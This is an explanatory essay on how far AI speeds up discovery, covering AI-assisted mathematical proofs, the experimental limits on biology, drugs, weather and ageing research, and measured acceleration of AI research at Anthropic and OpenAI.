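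The paper's 92 references give some clues about where the idea came from. They range from logic to tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions, and octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. One is a 2024 paper by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski, which showed that two conjectures, one about tensors and one about exponential-time algorithms, cannot both be true, so people had begun to connect these subjects before the AI systems did. The two companies' systems reached the result independently within the same month, which suggests that much of what they needed was already in the literature.

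People quickly simplified the argument. By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a somewhat slower algorithm. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler refutation. As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, experts could use an idea soon after seeing it, though they had not found it themselves.

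### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude.

People contributed more to this result than to Anthropic's work on 3-SAT. Alpöge had been interested in the problem since being a student. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting with a simpler setting and then moving to another that seemed to allow two ideas to be combined. Alpöge says that Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end.

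The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day, using several proof-checking programs. Nobody has a readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

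In March, Terence Tao said that mathematicians valued such problems partly because a solution would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge describes combining two ideas, which sounds more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics. But Williams writes that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that other fields can use.

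### Two disproofs

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

The model used familiar tools, though apparently nobody had applied them to this kind of problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Thomas Bloom emphasised the work people did afterwards to understand and improve the proof.

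Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If so, it stood for 80 years mainly because mathematicians put little effort into looking for a counterexample, rather than because one was hard to find. An AI system that tries to both prove and disprove every conjecture has an advantage on such problems even if it is no cleverer than the experts.

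AI also disproved the Jacobian conjecture in 2026. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Such a map can be undone near any point where a quantity from calculus, the Jacobian determinant, is not zero. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map. A counterexample is a map that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output.

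Anyone with algebra software can check such a map. But the map alone doesn't show how the system found it, so even an expert may be unable to tell whether it came from a deep idea or a long search.

### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> + *ax* + *b*. Mathematicians are interested in its rational points, where *x* and *y* are both fractions. A rule combines two rational points to give another, and the rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

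In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28. His technique starts with a family of curves that are guaranteed to have fairly high rank, then searches it for exceptional members with extra independent points. The record rose by only one in the next 18 years. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches that still used Elkies's technique raised it from at least 29 to at least 32 (Quanta Magazine, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, 2026).

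The pace rose from one step in 18 years to three in about three months, or roughly 200 times faster. This speedup is far larger than the multiplier of 70 from djbinder's counts, but it came from a 20-year-old method. A large multiplier is therefore poor evidence of a new kind of ability, and may partly reflect how few people were searching before.

### How much thinking the results took

If AI were only a faster mathematician, it should still need a great deal of thought to solve a problem that specialists had worked on for decades. The cost of OpenAI's October results suggests that it often needed less. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, worth $100 to $1,000. At 100 tokens a minute, that is one to 20 months of a person's working hours. OpenAI had already published ten results that cost about $2,000 in total to find, according to its announcement,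 quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

In the attempts model, these systems seem to have saved time by choosing better attempts as well as by thinking faster. Choosing better attempts would be closer to Bostrom's idea of quality than to his idea of speed.

This evidence is suggestive at best. A token doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of human thought, and the estimates leave out training and the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Specialists may also have spent less than 20 months on some of the problems, because a problem can stay open for decades when nobody is working on it.

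### Whether the ideas were new

The mathematician Roman Sauer often replaces a smooth geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, the study of how systems evolve over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this trick in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", but still calls the solutions "deeply creative".

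Two players who share entangled quantum particles cannot always win a certain game, and their chance of winning many copies of it at once falls as the number of copies grows. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that this chance falls at least at a moderate rate, and suspected that it falls exponentially. An AI has since proved the exponential rate. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the AI's proof starts where the 2016 paper left off, then uses further techniques to get past the limits of that paper's strategy. Yuen had tried an earlier model, GPT-5.5, on the problem a month before, and it made little progress.

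In both cases the system started with a person's idea and developed it in a way that person had not. This counts as a new method if "new" means that no one had used the argument before. It is weaker evidence that AI can form concepts unlike any in its training data, which Lerchner's abstraction barrier would rule out.

Some researchers make stronger claims. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October papers. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, says AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas and do far more than work quickly through arguments a strong researcher would understand anyway.

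Toby Ord is more sceptical. Patel quotes him as saying that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. Proving a theorem is a different achievement from inventing group theory, and all the results described here answered questions that people had posed. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Both can be right, in which case AI could keep solving famous problems without ever founding a new field.

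### How long people would have taken

The results also seem to show that AI can solve problems people could not solve in any feasible time. Nobody can confirm this without knowing how long people would have needed, and a problem's age is a bad estimate of that time.

The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old when Alpöge announced the proof. Hours later, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months before, and they are still checking it. If it is correct, people solved the problem at about the same time as AI, so AI saved little or no time. If it contains a gap that nobody can repair, a human proof might have taken decades or centuries longer, or might never have come.

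The draft's outcome could therefore change the multiplier for this problem from about one to a very large number, even though the AI system would be the same. A correct 900-page proof would also show that much of the 250,000 pages was unnecessary.

The Navier–Stokes result is also hard to interpret. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began work on 1 September and announced a week later that an internal model had proved they can. Patel gives the time as 88 hours. But outside mathematicians had unpublished research on the problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result. The model may have been a few months ahead of people.

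Forecasts made before these results don't help much. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Both estimates were wrong, even though they allowed for AI and experts could watch the systems improve. Forecasts of what people would do without AI are even harder to test, because almost no mathematicians will work that way from now on.

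The whole set of problems is stronger evidence than any one of them. Masullo may have been about to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but it is very unlikely that people were about to solve dozens of famous problems in the same six months after averaging less than one a year. AI clearly extended what mathematicians could do by the end of 2026, but nobody knows how much of this work they could have done without it by 2100.

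### Why a proof cannot show absolute reach

No mathematical proof could show that AI has solved something people could not solve with unlimited time. A computer can check a formal proof, so a person with endless paper could eventually find the same proof by universal search, which means systematically trying every possibility. If a statement has no proof, neither the person nor the machine could prove it.

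The strongest sense of "qualitative" therefore has to rest on evidence from outside mathematics, or on a comparison that denies people paper.

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group.

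If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem with a reasonably short proof. AI already finds many proofs without that guarantee. Fortnow calls this "Optiland", a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP but where encryption still works.

Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) doesn't expect AI to settle the question soon, because it would need new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. If this is right, current systems lack something that more speed would not supply. But the piece also admits that in 2022 its writer was still dreaming of an AI that could fill in the details of his proofs, and failed to imagine that one would soon find the proofs itself.

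### When people need to understand the answer

Mathematicians want more than to know that a theorem is true. On 3 September 2026, a few days before OpenAI's announcement about Navier–Stokes, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could hold back the field. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so a proof would hardly change weather forecasting. The problem was valuable because work on it could lead to further progress, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose. Later that month, he and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

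Sahai gives a practical reason for understanding what AI discovers in an essay that Tao published on his blog on 24 September. Suppose an AI designs an enormous fusion power plant that relies on principles nobody had thought of. It might prove that the design is safe, but a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the plant. People would still have to judge whether the model matches reality, and they couldn't rely on decades of experience with similar plants. Sahai therefore wants many more mathematicians, working in groups that might spend a term or a year on one set of AI-produced ideas.

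This would bring back some of the delay that mathematics otherwise avoids. If people must understand a result before using it, their pace limits how soon it is useful, however fast the AI system was. Understanding took some experts two days with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and may take months or years with the Riemann hypothesis. Sahai considers the objection that AI could also do the judging. That would remove the delay, but important decisions would then rest on reasons no person understood.

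### Whether other fields will follow

Patel thinks mathematics is an early example of what will happen wherever problems are well defined and AI systems can check their answers. He argues that understanding matters less in some of these fields than in mathematics. For example, a company that wants a more efficient training method needs it to work and may not care why it does. He therefore expects AI research to be among the next fields to change.

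The argument is strongest for programming and the design of algorithms, where a test can run in seconds and a system can learn from millions of attempts. It is weaker where a problem is well defined but each check is slow or expensive. Whether a drug prevents dementia is as clear a question as whether a conjecture is true, but answering it requires long trials in people.

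## What laboratory science implies for the timing of hard problems

Laboratory scientists, unlike mathematicians, have to wait for experiments. Human cells divide about once a day, and some studies of patients take decades, so faster thinking may not produce results much sooner.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this argument in late 2008 in his Technium essay *Thinkism*. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly was responding to a scenario in which a newly superhuman AI learns to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories and has a basic form of nanotechnology two days later. He imagined such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and predicted that not much would happen the next day.

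His reason is that the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Nobody could learn how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the measurements needed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Even after researchers design the right experiment, they must wait days, months or years for living things to respond.

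This is a good argument against an overnight transformation, the idea Kelly mainly set out to refute. He agrees that AI would speed up science, and even expects it to ask questions "no human would ask", but he doesn't estimate the speed-up. A shorter version of the essay, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that imagination and persistence often matter more in science than IQ. That point is weaker against superintelligence as most authors define it, because imagination is mental work too.

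*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to get experimental results sooner. Researchers can run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, or choose better experiments. A more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what another would need a thousand to learn.

The reply also describes inventions that came long after people had the means to make them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. People had lenses for more than 2,000 years before they built telescopes. A missing idea may have caused much of the delay. Nobody knows how many of today's open problems could be solved with existing means. The figures of ten and a thousand experiments are illustrative, not measured.

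### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, who expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold, also thinks that intelligence needs other things to be useful. He compares it to the pilots in an air force, since hiring more of them doesn't help much if there are no planes left to fly. He lists five limits:

- The speed of the outside world: cells, animals and machines take a certain time to respond, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
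- The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- Complexity: some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Human constraints: AI has to work within laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's willingness to change their habits.
- Physical law: nothing travels faster than light, and computation uses a minimum amount of energy.

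Amodei thinks that physical laws are absolute but that the other limits may not be. He expects those other limits to hold AI back at first, but thinks AI will find more and more ways around them. It might invent a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals, help to build the larger accelerator that physicists need, or make some clinical trials unnecessary.

McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* gives a more modest example. Almost every experiment in molecular biology requires researchers to copy a piece of DNA and put it into cells. This takes up to a week, partly because they grow the DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best. McCarty estimates that bacteria growing twice as fast would save a day or two. One species of bacteria already doubles every 9.4 minutes.

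Working around a limit also takes time. A larger accelerator would relieve the shortage of data, but someone would have to build it first. Amodei's reply is therefore much stronger for forecasts about the next twenty years than for those about the first year after superintelligence arrives.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape helps biologists understand how the protein works and where a drug might attach. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have determined about 130,000 different structures this way since the 1970s. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released structures that its AI system AlphaFold2 had predicted for 365,000 proteins. A year later it had released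 more than 200 million.

At the average pace of the past half-century, about 2,600 protein structures a year, laboratories would need some 77,000 years to produce 200 million. Faster thinking alone would not have closed that gap, because somebody would still have to prepare every protein and collect the data. Quicker analysis could still save much of a year on each protein, since the median time between collecting the data and submitting a structure is 11 months.

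Trying every possible shape on a faster computer would not have worked either. A chain of 100 amino acids can take about 10<sup>47</sup> shapes, and testing them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10<sup>26</sup> years. AlphaFold2 instead compares related proteins from many species to find patterns that show which parts of the chain are likely to end up close together.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a regular competition for programs that predict protein structures, in which a score of 90 counts as equal to an experimental result. Through 2016, the winners' average score had rarely passed 40. The first version of AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

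This was a new method, but it depended on decades of earlier experiments. AlphaFold2 learned from structures that laboratories had been adding to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. That archive has kept growing, and RCSB PDB reports that it held more than 250,000 entries by the end of February 2026.

Laboratories have not cut back on experiments because of the predictions. Hill and Stein found no noticeable fall in the number of new experimental structures after 2021. Researchers often use a predicted structure as a starting point for interpreting their own data. Hill and Stein caution that specialists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, and that predictions may replace more experiments as they improve and gain researchers' trust.

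AlphaFold2's predictions have changed which proteins researchers study. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of experimental work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold2 was released, mainly among proteins with high-confidence predictions.

So far, the benefit of AlphaFold2 has shrunk at each later stage of research. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others. For example, a team studying fertilisation in zebrafish used a predicted structure to guess that three sperm proteins work together, then confirmed it with experiments. Early drug research on the newly predicted proteins showed no such rise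 within three years, although the data are noisy and omit much of companies' work.

### New drugs

Hill and Stein report that a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Researchers have to find a target in the body, usually a protein involved in the disease, and a molecule that acts on it. They then test the molecule in animals and finally in people.

AI has shortened the search for candidate drugs. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by Insilico Medicine, reports that the company takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. That saves about one and a half to three years. Suppose a 12-year project spends three years choosing a candidate. If AI made the choice instantly, the project would still take nine years.

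Testing and approval take up most of the remaining time. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives US Food and Drug Administration figures for the three phases of human trials.

| Phase | Main purpose | People taking part | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Signs that the drug works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
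| 3 | Comparison with the alternative | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the percentages shows that only about one drug in 16 gets through all three phases. A system that designs candidates faster gives researchers more drugs to test, but they could avoid most of the failures if a system could predict which drugs would work.

Insilico's drug rentosertib shows how development time divides between finding a drug and testing it. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and AI helped find both the target and the molecule. AJMC reports that choosing the candidate took 18 months. The first safety tests in people were complete 30 months after the search for a target began. In the next trial, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

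The company began phase 3 in July 2026. Respiratory Therapy reports that the company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Adding centres could speed up recruitment, but the trial would still take at least a year because each patient's treatment lasts that long.

There is little evidence so far that AI chooses drugs that work better. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-developed drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but that this advantage might not last into later trials. Phase 1 trials also mainly test safety. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial.

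As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that regulators are due to rule on in early 2027. It beat a rival drug in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). But Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug.

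Amodei argues that drug trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need very large trials to measure the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. He expects much better drugs to get through trials in about a year, and points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months. Saquinavir, the first drug of its type against HIV, took six years. But both diseases were emergencies, so an equally good drug for a less urgent disease might take longer.

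### Hurricane forecasts and chaos

Weather forecasters can test their forecasts against each hurricane, even though they cannot run experiments on hurricanes. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its WeatherNext model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company describes this as roughly a decade of progress in meteorology.

Conventional models rely mainly on current readings of the atmosphere, while Google's system also uses patterns in past hurricanes (Fortune, 2025). Its developers trained it on global weather data and records of historical cyclones, then evaluated it on storms from 2023 to 2025, according to *WeatherNext*. They could test each version without waiting for new storms because they already knew what the old ones had done.

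This doesn't mean that AI could supply another century of progress in the same way. *Living Together* (2017) divides prediction into two problems, modelling how the world changes and getting data about its present state. Newton's laws describe how a ball bounces, but nobody can use them to predict where it will go next without knowing where it is now. WeatherNext is a better model, but in a chaotic system small errors in the data grow until they ruin the forecast, even if the model is perfect.

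If errors double every τ days, a forecast stays useful for

$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

days, where ε is the error in the first measurements and *E* is the largest error that users can accept. As an illustration, suppose that errors double every two days and that the first error is a thirty-second of the acceptable one. The forecast is useful for ten days. Measurements twice as accurate would add only two days, and a useful 30-day forecast would require measurements about 1,000 times as accurate. A system that thought a thousand times faster but used the same measurements would still be limited to ten days.

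Some things that look chaotic may follow patterns too complicated for people to understand, which Noah Smith calls "cloud laws" on Noahpinion. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer use language, with little success. Language models then learned to write fluently, though no one could state the rules. Smith suggests that plasma, turbulence or economies might have similar patterns. If they do, AI would be using methods that people lack, and could make predictions that no group of people could match in practice.

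Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, are more sceptical. They think trained people already forecast events such as elections almost as well as is possible, because the outcomes depend so much on chance.

### Slowing human ageing

Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might not cure ageing. If a treatment is possible, researchers still have to find it and show that it works. McCarty notes that ageing unfolds over an entire lifespan. If healthy people began a treatment at 50 and would otherwise live to about 80, researchers would have to follow them for 30 years or more to see directly whether they lived longer.

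Researchers could get an earlier answer by testing the treatment in older people. Suppose 5% of untreated 80-year-olds die each year. If the treatment halved that rate, a one-year trial with about 900 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, by the usual statistical standard. If it reduced the rate by only a tenth, the trial would need about 28,000 people in each group. A very effective treatment would therefore be much easier to test, as Amodei argues for drugs in general.

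But a one-year trial could not show whether people who started the treatment at 50 would gain decades of life, or whether it caused harm that took 20 years to appear.

Another option is to measure something that changes sooner, such as a chemical in the blood that predicts how long people will live. Researchers could check the prediction immediately if they had stored blood samples from people whose later health was on record. However, a drug might change the chemical without slowing ageing, and to rule that out, researchers would have to follow people who had taken the drug. Amodei hopes that AI will produce cell, animal or computer models that predict human results more accurately, and thinks this will be particularly important for ageing.

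*Think Twice* suggests that researchers may not need to understand ageing completely, because repairing the damage faster than it builds up might be enough. This could save years of basic research, but it would not shorten the follow-up, so people might begin taking a successful treatment decades before anyone could prove that it lengthened their lives.

### Simulation as a substitute for experiment

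If a computer could accurately simulate a cell or a patient, researchers could replace many slow experiments with fast calculations. Kelly expected people to build such simulations one day, but argued that testing them would still take as long as the processes they simulate. WeatherNext is a partial counterexample, because its developers could test it on past storms. Kelly's argument is stronger when a simulation has to predict something new, such as how patients will respond to a drug that nobody has taken.

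More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell". McCarty argues that computation alone cannot produce one, because biologists don't know enough about real cells. *E. coli* is the most widely studied microbe, but nobody knows what hundreds of its genes do. Biologists also can't reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene they put into it.

Removing even a single gene can have puzzling effects. When scientists deleted the gene for Akt1, an important signalling protein, in mice, about 40% died soon after birth, while the rest appeared entirely normal. Other proteins can sometimes take over the work of a missing one, which makes the effect of any change hard to predict from a list of genes.

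Better reasoning can't fully make up for missing measurements. AlphaFold2 could learn from a large archive of known protein structures, each recorded as a fixed shape. A virtual cell would have to predict how thousands of kinds of molecules change together, but most current methods measure only some of them, and only at a single moment. Researchers would have to invent better instruments and run many more experiments before a virtual cell could replace today's experiments.

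A simulation can also leave out something that its developers didn't know was important. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months working out why a project was failing. The cause was a chemical that leaked from a rubber gasket and interfered with a reaction. A simulation of the planned experiment would probably have left out the gasket and predicted success.

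### How the timing depends on the kind of advantage

The next table compares faster thinking, a larger workforce and a reduced need for experiments. Its figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and depend on these assumptions:

- Protein structures: each takes 18 months to determine, including 11 months of thinking. The total for people uses their average pace since the 1970s, and the last column uses the year between DeepMind's first release and its release of 200 million predictions.
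- A new drug: people need four attempts, each with three years of design and nine years of testing and approval. A fast AI system still needs a year for each design, because somebody has to make and test the molecules.
- Hurricane forecasts: an extra day of warning requires ten improvements, each with nine months of thinking and three months of testing. Each improvement builds on the last.
- Ageing: people need three attempts, each with five years of thinking and 30 years of follow-up.

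Extra researchers can test all the drugs or all the ageing treatments at once. A system that needs far fewer experiments thinks at human speed but succeeds on its first attempt.

| Problem | People alone | AI only thinks faster | Many more AI researchers | AI needs far fewer experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the structures of 200 million proteins | 77,000 years | 30,000 years | 77 years with 1,000 times as many laboratories | 1 year |
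| Finding a drug for a disease that has none | 48 years | 40 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| Giving one more day of hurricane warning | 10 years | 2.5 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| Forecasting weather 30 days ahead with today's measurements | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |
| Finishing a trial that follows patients for one year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Proving that a treatment started at 50 lengthens life | 105 years | 90 years | 35 years | 35 years |

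A forecaster who assumes that AI only thinks faster would expect the drug 28 years later, and the proof about ageing 55 years later, than one who assumes that AI needs far fewer experiments. The two forecasters would agree about the one-year trial and the 30-day weather forecast.

Extra researchers help more than faster thinking with the drug, but they don't help with the hurricane forecast, which is serial work.

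Cost could also limit a larger workforce, because determining 200 million protein structures by experiment would cost about $20 trillion at the price Hill and Stein give.

Even a system that thought instantly and chose the right treatment for ageing on its first attempt would need 30 years to prove that the treatment worked. For ageing, the standard of proof matters more than the kind of AI. If regulators accepted three-year trials in older people instead of 30 years of follow-up, human researchers could finish all three attempts in 24 years without AI.

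## Measured speed-ups in AI research and what forecasters infer

AI research is the one field where people are measuring how much AI speeds up the work instead of only guessing. The companies that build AI systems also use them for research, and have begun to publish records of both. Most of their experiments are run on computers. These experiments are much quicker than medical trials, but can require far more computing power than checking a proof.

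### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Staff of the evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

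METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. By this measure, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase in the growth rate, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

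Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for these speed-ups. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The public figures also cover only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they reflect ability on less clearly specified ones.

The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Few people attributed that acceleration to AI doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. The rise in Anthropic's scores accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later than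 OpenAI did.

More data could help distinguish the two explanations, because a single improvement in training would raise the growth rate once and leave it there, while AI that speeds up its own development should keep raising it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to dismiss the change as one unusually good model followed by a return to the old pace. That is a fair point against a single jump in ability, but it doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, which involves a lasting change in the growth rate.

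### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

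Doubling the success rate doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose a researcher did only tasks of this length and could delegate them and spot failures instantly. The researcher would be 1.3 times as fast if agents completed 23% of the work, and 1.9 times as fast if they completed 46%. The real gain could be smaller, because checking the results takes time, or larger, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone.

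The test measures the size of a task by how long it takes a person. It doesn't show whether an agent solved the task as a person would, and any task measured this way is one that people can do.

OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Some used far more, up to $23,000 a day according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Spending on this scale suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it does not measure research output.

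### The fall in pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts tokens after pretraining, so lower is better.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on code that was not in their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Loss is a logarithm, and if it is a natural one, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about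 17% a year after.

This doesn't mean that AI research as a whole is going seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains in mathematics and programming. Broader measures of ability, including the ECI, do not show the same sudden change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model can be better at predicting each token without being much better at using a long chain of reasoning.

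The timing may also be misleading. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs bigger. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could benefit all at once from two years of ordinary human research and from computing power it had not yet been able to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around then as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, AI may have had little to do with the change, and the fast decline should end once OpenAI has caught up.

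### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher

Forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up researchers as well as results. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra starts from the doubled pace and works backwards to estimate how much AI speeds up the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

AI systems improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better algorithms. Call the yearly growth from compute *g*<sub>c</sub> and the yearly growth from algorithms *g*<sub>a</sub>. If total growth doubles while growth from compute stays the same, algorithms have to supply all of the increase, and their own growth must rise by a factor of

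$$\frac{2(g_a + g_c) - g_c}{g_a} = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_a}$$

The factor is 3 if algorithms and compute previously contributed equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power doesn't change, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. After allowing for that, Cotra guesses that AI has multiplied researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

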